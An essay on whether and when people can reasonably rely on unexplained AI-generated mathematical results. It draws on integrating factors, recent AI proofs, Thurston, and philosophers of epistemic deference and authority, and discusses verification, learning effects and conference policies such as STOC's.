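The physicist David Deutsch, in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), imagines that visitors from another planet give us an oracle that correctly predicts the result of any experiment we describe but never explains anything. Deutsch thinks science would go on much as before, though the oracle would make it unnecessary if its purpose were prediction. Given the plans of a spaceship, the oracle could predict that it will explode on take-off, but we would still have to work out why and design a better one. The oracle would save us the cost of running experiments, which already give us the same results.

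A model that returned a correct integrating factor for every equation would be an oracle of this kind. With it, Anna could solve any equation she was given, but she would not know which equations have simple factors, or how to adjust an engineering problem so that its equation has one.

Still, an oracle can help people to understand if they choose their questions well. Suppose Anna asks for factors when the last term in the second coefficient is −y², −2y², −3y² and −4y², and receives

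e^(x/y)/(x + y)², y e^(x/y)/(x + 2y)³, y² e^(x/y)/(x + 3y)⁴, y³ e^(x/y)/(x + 4y)⁵.

She can guess the general formula from this list and prove it with one check for general m. She might then wonder what is special about x + 2y, set it to zero, and find that the line x + 2y = 0 is a solution. She would then be close to Carla's explanation. She needs some luck, because every equation has infinitely many integrating factors, and an oracle that multiplied each answer by a different function of H would hide the pattern.

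A formula gives more to work with than the answer from Deutsch's oracle, since "it will explode" has no structure to examine. Van den Essen started from the factored third coordinate of the Jacobian counterexample, and other mathematicians had a definite map to explain. AI had supplied the map without an explanation. When Terence Tao wrote an account of it on What's new to "digest" the construction for himself, he used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some of the calculations.

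### Thurston and the proofs of 2026

Mathematicians were arguing about the purpose of proofs long before models could write them. William Thurston set out the best-known view in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), which holds that mathematicians succeed when they enable people to understand and think more clearly about mathematics, and that counting theorems doesn't measure this. He thought the controversy over the computer proof of the four-colour theorem arose because people wanted to understand the proof, and had little to do with doubts about the theorem's truth. He compares them to beginners who have a computer print the first 10,000 primes and then realise that they didn't want the list.

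Thurston also thought that people understand the same thing in many ways. He lists seven ways of thinking about the derivative, among them a slope, a speed, a rule for manipulating symbols and what you see through a very powerful microscope, and says the list could go on forever. Even something as small as μ can be understood in at least two ways, by matching coefficients and by splitting the equation.

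People often quote this essay as a general philosophy of mathematics, but *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that Thurston was also defending himself. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had used his work on geometry as an example of a great insight published without a complete proof. In *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, they replied that understanding comes on many levels and that Thurston was describing the one a teacher hopes to give students. They also warned that someone with his extraordinary ability should be careful about generalising from his own needs. Their dispute was over how far insight could get ahead of proof, whereas the problem in 2026 was a correct answer that came without an explanation.

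OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem came with a 166-page paper. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford says it has been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University believes the proof could help the field after serious rewriting, but "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much". He complains that the paper doesn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones or show how an idea in one place feeds into another. Poincaré's readers wanted the same things. Tristan Buckmaster called the paper terribly written, and admitted that the heavily AI-influenced paper he rushed out in response was not very well written either.

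Thurston's description of how mathematicians talk to each other helps explain the frustration. He observed that within a specialism, one person can often explain the solution of a major problem to another in a few minutes. The same proof takes an hour as a talk and 15 or 20 pages as a paper, and experts read the paper for the ideas it leaves unstated. This kind of communication depends on somebody already having the idea, but for the Navier–Stokes proof, readers had to start from the paper.

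The Riemann proof is even harder to understand. In slides for a talk, Macbeth (2025) described a "nightmare" in which AI proves the Riemann hypothesis in a million lines of incomprehensible code and mathematicians spend the rest of their lives trying to work out what it means. The actual proof has 17 million lines. Claude also described it in ordinary language, but the description was more than 250,000 pages long and Levent Alpöge decided not to release it, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). Mathematicians know that the proof is correct but "just don't know what the proof is", says Kevin Buzzard, who helped to verify the result.

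The bare answer to this problem was worth less than usual because hardly anyone had doubted the hypothesis, and mathematicians had already proved many results by assuming it. "We really wanted to know why it was true," Maynard said (Hindustan Times, *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, 2026). Many had expected that a proof would need new concepts, just as subtracting three from two needs negative numbers, and that these would be useful elsewhere. Nobody yet knows whether the proof contains such concepts.

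Mathematicians disagree about whether Alpöge should have published the proof in this state. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago, who tells his students that understanding is the goal, defended him. Calegari compared Alpöge to someone who finds the volume containing the proof in a library of every possible book, and said that Alpöge never claimed to have written it in the traditional sense. "Now the work on RH can begin," Calegari wrote. Eugenia Cheng was less impressed. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes her comparing the proof to a helicopter that flies to the top of Everest, which is a great achievement in helicopter technology but has nothing to do with mountaineering.

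Cheng's comparison fits the helicopter's passengers better than the people who come after them. Someone who lands on the summit can look down and see possible routes, as roughly happened with the Jacobian counterexample. The ideas in a long proof may take longer to find. In October, OpenAI's model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis, in a 199-page paper. By late November, researchers had found many familiar ideas in it. Jonathan Keating of Oxford says people had toyed with these ideas but hadn't managed to put them together. At first glance, he thinks the Riemann proof uses completely different ingredients. Alpöge expects most of his own argument to turn out to be unnecessary once somebody finds a simpler route. The complaints quoted here were all made within about two weeks of an announcement, so they are good evidence of how the proofs read at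 first but poor evidence of what people will eventually learn from them.

In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, Buzzard also mentions papers with 20 authors in which each author understands one part and nobody understands the whole, "and that's fine". But those 20 people can answer questions about their own parts. When Alpöge announced his proof, nobody, except perhaps Claude, could answer questions about some parts of it.

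### Whether the model understands the factor

Avigad's account allows for a model to understand mathematics. He wants a theory of mathematical abilities that applies equally to students, neural networks and whole communities of mathematicians, and he leaves it to other sciences to explain how each produces those abilities. So we can test the model that returned μ on the changed equations. In a new conversation, without web search, we can ask it for a factor when the coefficients are (x + 7)y and −(x² + 7x − xy − 4y²). The factor y³e^(x/y)/(x + 4y)⁵ is correct, and remembering the published μ would not be enough to produce it. We can also ask which changes would make the factor fail, including the equation in which both lines survive but μ still fails. A model that does all this reliably has many of Carla's abilities.

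The model could pass even if it cannot report how it first found μ. Carla may have forgotten how she came to her explanation, and nobody would conclude from that that she doesn't understand it.

Ability views also make understanding a matter of degree. FISolver, the small model that searches for first integrals, does well only on answers like those it was trained on, and it cannot explain any of them. Hills would not credit it with understanding why. A general chatbot can explain, follow a correction and handle related cases, but its abilities can be strangely uneven. GPT-5.4 is skilled at olympiad proofs but readily "proves" false statements, which we don't expect from someone who understands what makes a statement true.

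A sceptic will say that no performance of this kind shows that a model understands. The Maple package that carries out the Prelle–Singer search would also find factors for the changed equations, and few people think it understands anything. John Searle made the general argument in 1980 by imagining a person who knows no Chinese answering questions in Chinese by following a rule book for the symbols. The answers look like those of a Chinese speaker, but the person doesn't understand a word. Searle argued that a computer running a program understands no more than that person does. Strevens's simple view leaves room for this doubt, because in 2013 he described grasping as a direct mental apprehension of how things are. If that requires a mind, tests with integrating factors cannot establish that a model has it. His later proposal, that grasp is the ability to recognise instances, is easier for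 a machine to satisfy.

Chuma and colleagues are sceptical for a different reason. They argue that people reason partly to persuade one another, and that a language model has learned this persuasive side from written text without the judgement that normally restrains it. They compare the model to the sophists in Plato's dialogues, who produce conviction without knowledge. This description fits a model that defends a false theorem, but it fits less well when the model's formulas keep passing a check that persuasion cannot influence. The paper also promotes its authors' own memory system as part of the remedy.

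The Maple example shows that finding correct factors is too weak a test by itself. Maple runs its search for each new equation and cannot predict, from the loss of one line, that a factor will fail. If a model could also predict this and explain why, an ability theorist would have little reason to deny that it understands the result. The sceptic would still object, but the objection would be about minds in general rather than integrating factors.

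Even if the model understands μ, the user doesn't gain that understanding just by receiving the formula. Thurston called the transfer of understanding from one person to another "hard and tricky", and help from a model can hinder it. Chuma and colleagues cite a study by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which software developers had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used an AI assistant ended up understanding the library less well than those who didn't. Someone in Anna's position might learn more by asking the model for a few variations of the equation without answers, predicting what will happen to the factor in each, and then running the check.

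## When relying on the answer is reasonable

People generally accept copying an antiderivative from a table of integrals, though those who do it rarely know how it was found. Using μ = e^(x/y)/(x + y)² without understanding it can be just as reasonable, depending on how much the user has checked and what happens if the unchecked part is wrong.

### Belief, acceptance and deference

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished believing a claim from accepting it, as Alston explains in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*. On Cohen's view, to believe a claim is to be disposed to feel that it is true when you consider it. To accept it is to have or adopt a "policy of deeming, positing, or postulating" it, a definition Frankish (2004) also quotes in *The premising machine*. You then use the claim as a premise in deciding what to do or think. We can choose what to accept, though we can't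 directly choose what to believe.

In Alston's example, a football captain thinks the other team will probably run through the middle. The captain isn't sure but has to put the players somewhere, so the captain accepts that this is the play and lines them up to meet it. Alston adds that acceptance is a more positive attitude than adopting a working hypothesis. An engineer who tries out μ to see what happens has only assumed that it works, while one who builds on it has accepted it.

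A user's belief in an answer may not match their reasons for accepting it. A user who has finished the algebra may still feel uneasy about such an odd formula, but has good reason to accept it. If a user feels certain because the model sounded certain, they would be wise not to rely on the formula yet. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that it can be reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another, because the practical pressures differ.

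Deference means taking something as true because a source says so, without verifying it oneself. Someone who completes the exactness check does not defer to the model about μ, but may still defer about other things. A user who repeats the model's claim that the curves H = C are all the solutions is deferring, and is wrong about two lines. If the model also chose the equation, say from a verbal description of a chemical reactor, the user is trusting it about chemistry, which calculations with μ cannot test.

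### Depending on experts

Everyone defers to others about most things. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argues that a person can rationally believe a claim if they have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it, even if they can't follow the expert's reasons or fully understand the claim. He adds that insisting on thinking the matter through alone would often be irrational, because an untrained person's judgement is worse than the expert's.

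Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors. Roughly 50 physicists spent about 50 person-years collecting the data, and the team measured 300,000 interesting events to find 47 of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors wouldn't know how their colleagues got a given number in the paper. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence, or only the group knows it.

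He also claims that B's reasons are evidence only that A knows the subject, not evidence for p. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects this claim but agrees that experts depend on one another. Almassi seems to be right. If a source is usually correct, its saying that p makes p more probable, and so is evidence for p.

Hardwig's account fits a language model badly in one respect. He says that a chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has the evidence. A table of integrals meets this condition because somebody once worked out each entry. When a user accepts μ from a model without testing it, the chain may end at the model, and the user has only the model's record to rely on, with no good reason to think that the model carried out any inquiry.

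Linda Zagzebski's theory gives more weight to a good record. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) holds that another person is an authority for me if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what that person believes than by working it out myself. According to what she calls the pre-emption thesis, the authority's belief should then replace my own reasons, not simply be added to them.

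Some invented numbers show why someone might follow a model's answer even when confident of a different one. Suppose a model gives a correct integrating factor 95% of the time. A student who always follows it on 1,000 problems is right 950 times. Another student follows it except on 300 problems where she feels confident of her own answer, and on those she is right 80% of the time. She gets 665 right by following the model and 240 right on her own. Her total of 905 is 45 lower than the first student's, even though her confidence was usually justified.

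The argument fails if she has better grounds than confidence. If the model's formula failed her exactness check, she should reject it, however good the model's record is. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) calls Zagzebski's approach "Hobbesian" and objects to the demand that people give up their own reasons. This critique applies to human authorities as much as to any other kind.

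### Whether a model can be an authority

Zagzebski was writing about people and institutions such as the Catholic Church. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, extends the debate to machines, drawing on the philosopher Rico Hauswald. If authority requires beliefs and an intention to communicate, a language model may not qualify. Under Hauswald's approach, the test is instead whether a source is in a better position to provide reliable knowledge, and some AI systems plausibly are.

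Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, replies to Hauswald that a model cannot be an authority because it cannot take responsibility or answer for what it says. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, raises a problem for science as a whole. Scientists now depend on opaque AI tools, which are not accountable, but most accounts of scientific collaboration say that researchers must trust one another, not merely rely on one another, and that only accountable agents can be trusted in this sense.

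These objections don't show that relying on a model is always unreasonable. Nobody holds a thermometer accountable, but people rely on one after checking its readings against other thermometers. The objections do show that some of the usual safeguards are missing. A consultant who supplies a false formula can lose clients or a licence, but nothing comparable happens to a model. Responsibility falls on people instead. *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* (2025) argues that researchers who hand work to an AI remain fully responsible for mistakes in the final product, though the AI's designers may sometimes share that responsibility.

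A model's record is also harder to use than a person's. It belongs to a particular version, which the company can replace, and success on one kind of problem is surprisingly weak evidence of success on another. A user can question a model for as long as they like, but it may defend a false answer or withdraw a true one. Today's chatbots often express doubt, so Lange's claim that AI systems lack signs of failure such as hesitation and self-doubt is too strong. But the doubts chatbots express are an unreliable guide to their errors.

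Hardwig allows a layperson to refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome or is acting in bad faith. A company that sells access to a model has a stake in the model's reputation. This is a reason to discount the company's advertising, but not to discount a formula that has passed a check.

Lange proposes that users treat a model's answer as one reason among others. They should defer to it unless the question lies outside the area where people have tested the model, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or they have evidence that the model probably did not consider. In ordinary cases this comes close to Zagzebski's view, since a user who finds none of these four problems ends up following the model's answer. The first problem is already a worry for μ, because a good record on textbook equations may not extend to an equation that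 the textbook methods could not solve. Checking μ directly takes half a page of algebra, which is easier than settling whether the record extends that far.

### Four uses of the same factor

Suppose a user needs only the value of y at x = 2.1 on the solution through (2, 1). Solving H = C numerically gives y ≈ 1.1075. The user can check this without μ by following the slope −P/Q from the original equation. One step of the Runge–Kutta method, a standard way to do this, uses four estimates of the slope: 1, 1.0684, 1.0770 and 1.1613. Their average, with the middle two counted twice, is 1.0753, so y rises from 1 to about 1.1075 as x increases by 0.1.

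This is enough if the user needs only the one number, provided the equation is the right one. The user doesn't need to know why μ works or whether H = C misses any solutions elsewhere. An error would probably waste an hour's work.

Engineering software that evaluates the formula thousands of times a day needs much more. Ordinary computer arithmetic cannot represent numbers above about 1.8 × 10^308, or roughly e^709. At (1, 0.001) the exponent x/y is 1,000, so the program gets infinity for μ, although the solution there is a nearly flat curve with slope 0.001. At (1, −0.001) the exponent is −1,000, so the program gets zero. A numerical test of exactness at that point would then compare zero with zero and pass, even with the wrong factor e^(x/y)/(x + y).

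The equation may also change from one run to the next. The general factor for a last term of −my², y^(m − 1)e^(x/y)/(x + my)^(m + 1), works for whole numbers m. But if a sensor supplies m = 2.5 and y is −1, the program has to compute (−1)^1.5, which is not a real number. Tests with m = 1, 2 and 3 would not reveal this fault. Replacing y and x + my by their absolute values in the two powers fixes it.

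The engineers therefore have to check the general formula, the range of inputs, the arithmetic near the lines where μ is undefined, and whether the equation itself matches measurements of the real device. They can also have the program follow the slope independently and raise an alarm if H drifts. They don't need to explain how the model found μ, but they should explain why μ stops working when the coefficients change, because somebody will eventually edit the code. If one input in 100,000 causes a failure, a program that runs a million times a day will fail about ten times a day, and the harm depends on what the program controls.

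For homework, whether a student can reasonably rely on the answer depends on the instructions. If the exercise supplies an integrating factor and asks for the solutions, the student doesn't need to know where the factor came from. If it asks the student to find one, a correct formula without an explanation defeats the purpose of the exercise. An error loses the student a few marks, but a right answer can also do harm if the student learns nothing from it.

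There is good experimental evidence of this harm. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems than those with only their notes and textbook, but 17% worse on a later exam without the chatbot. A version that gave hints designed by teachers raised practice scores by 127% and largely removed the harm. How the students used the model seems to have mattered more than whether they used one. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI similarly said, in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026), that people might soon outsource thinking but could not outsource understanding.

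An error in a published paper could spread to every later paper that uses the result. The half page of algebra can go into the text or an appendix, where any reader can repeat it. The authors should also search the literature, where they would find the paper by Duarte and colleagues. They need a proof if they claim to have every solution, and a derivation if they claim to have a method. They can leave out how the model found the formula, as long as they say that this is unexplained.

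Dellsén's *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* gives a reason to hold authors to a higher standard than other users. Laypeople may do best by deferring, but Dellsén thinks that not relying on other people's word is still a good ideal for experts. An expert who merely passes on a model's claim gives readers no independent second opinion, though they may think they have one.

Physicists recently worked in roughly this way on a problem about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer and a stronger internal OpenAI model proved it after running for 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week examining the solution in detail and checking the calculations by hand before posting a paper.

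In other papers, the model does more of the work. *AI and Chiral Fermions* describes a 123-page preprint by the physicist Nathaniel Craig, written while he was visiting OpenAI. Craig proposed the strategy but calls the final proof "Astra-led", after the model GPT-6 Astra. He and his colleagues suggested tests, including verification in Lean, and the model carried them out. This disclosure lets readers see which parts rest on a person's judgement. It also shows that the model tested its own proof, so a careful reader would want to rerun the tests and check exactly which statement Lean verified.

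### What one conference now requires

Theoretical computer scientists have begun to demand more than a correct proof. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of their leading conferences, requires authors to submit a video explaining their paper for its 2027 meeting. In *Explaining the New Policies*, STOC's committee argues that AI tools make it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them, and it worries about talks at which the speakers cannot answer basic questions about their own work.

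According to STOC's call for papers, the video must last 20 to 30 minutes and cover the work, its context and what is new in it. All authors must be human, take full responsibility for the contents and disclose substantial use of AI. The paper must also contain proofs that let readers fully verify its main claims. Reviewers still judge the paper, and the video stays private.

None of this requires an account of the model's process. An author who got μ from a model could explain the exactness check, reconstruct the factor by the Prelle–Singer method and describe the missing lines without knowing how the model found it. The rule concerns whether a person understands the result now.

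The test is imperfect because an author can rehearse a script that a model wrote, and nobody can interrupt a recording. The Stanford Daily reported that Terence Tao has proposed a stricter measure, "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions". The committee calls its rules experiments, and reviewers won't announce their decisions until February 2027. Despite the requirement, STOC's public list has 1,665 papers, up from about 800 at earlier meetings and above the 1,200 to 1,600 the committee expected. There might have been even more without the requirement.

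Other institutions have focused on responsibility. In May 2026 the preprint server arXiv announced one-year bans for authors who leave clear signs of unchecked AI text in a paper. Its code of conduct, as quoted in Maruccia (2026), makes each author responsible for everything in the paper, whatever tool produced it. An author can meet that standard without understanding the result, but doing so carries considerable risk.

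### The case for refusing

A person could agree that μ is correct and still think that accepting unexplained answers is a bad habit. Accepting any one answer may be harmless, but people who stop deriving results will gradually lose the ability to derive them, and perhaps to notice when a result no longer applies. They will then need the model for the next problem and have to accept whatever terms its owner sets.

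Some evidence supports the worry about skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied examinations done without AI at four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one growth of the relevant kind in 28.4% of these patients before the clinics adopted the system and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised experiment, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. Finding growths by eye is also a very different skill from calculus.

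The Turkish experiment is closer, but it measured students who had not yet learned the material, not experts losing a skill. Neither study shows that mathematicians will forget how to find integrating factors. Some loss might not matter anyway. Few engineers can still extract a square root by hand, and this has not made bridges worse. Losing the ability to check would be much worse, because people need to check a formula before they can safely accept it from a source that is often wrong.

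Having to rely on the supplier of an answer is already a practical problem. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. The Hindustan Times reported that the company was withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Until the proof is released, outsiders have to take the company's word for the result. According to *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), OpenAI had finished formalising the proof ten days before the announcement, and a group of mathematicians advising the company called for its immediate release.

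A published answer can leave people dependent too. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, the assumption that computers can solve certain problems only by trying nearly every possibility. Russell Impagliazzo, who helped propose it, told AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that he would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain the thinking, which is often more valuable than the solution. He thought access to the model was the closest substitute. His colleague Ramamohan Paturi pointed out that releasing a proof does not give everyone the tool that produced it.

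The objection is weaker for a person who needs only μ than for one who keeps needing new answers, because a checked formula keeps working even if the company raises its prices or closes. Refusing to use the formula would preserve a person's skill only if they then looked for a factor by hand.

### Heaviside's operators

A correct integrating factor can save a long search, and insisting on an explanation first would mean doing without a result that anyone can verify. Scientists and engineers have successfully used many methods before they understood them. Oliver Heaviside, a self-taught English electrical engineer, famously did this in the late nineteenth century.

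Heaviside solved differential equations by treating the instruction "differentiate" as if it were a number, p. Take y' + y = x², which an integrating factor solved at the start. In his notation it becomes (1 + p)y = x². Dividing by 1 + p and expanding the fraction as an ordinary series gives

y = (1 − p + p² − …)x² = x² − 2x + 2.

The series stops because differentiating x² three times gives zero. The result matches the earlier solution except that it omits the term Ce^(−x). Elementary algebra does not justify dividing by an instruction to differentiate.

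Mathematicians objected to Heaviside's work on operators. The Royal Society published two parts of it and rejected the third in 1894, after a critical referee's report. Heaviside asked whether he should refuse his dinner because he did not fully understand digestion. Engineers kept using his methods, and in 1916 the mathematician Thomas Bromwich justified many of them with integrals of complex functions. Students now learn a related method, the Laplace transform.

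His critics had a point too. For y' + y = 1/x the same trick gives

y = 1/x + 1/x² + 2/x³ + 6/x⁴ + …,

and this series diverges for every x. At x = 10 the first five terms add up to 0.11284, very close to the solution e^(−x)Ei(x), which is about 0.11315. But the thirtieth term alone is about 8.8. Someone who assumed that more terms always help would turn an excellent answer into nonsense. Heaviside often got good results from divergent series, but a user needed his experience or a later theory to know where to stop.

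So the example supports accepting individual answers that pass a check, but it gives much weaker support for applying an unexplained method wherever it seems to work. It also differs from the model's case because Heaviside published his rules, so other people could learn them, apply them to new circuits and discover where they failed. A user who receives only μ has no rules to learn. And people remember Heaviside because his methods turned out well. Nobody has counted the unexplained methods that engineers tried and abandoned, so famous successes are weak evidence of how often trusting such methods works.

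Someone who waits for an explanation also can't be sure when it will come, or whether it will. Bromwich's justification took about two decades, whereas mathematicians explained the Jacobian counterexample within days. Perhaps no one will ever try to explain an integrating factor used in one company's software. The engineers who rely on it can at least record the equation, the completed check and the inputs on which they tested the formula, so that anyone who later changes the program knows which work to repeat.
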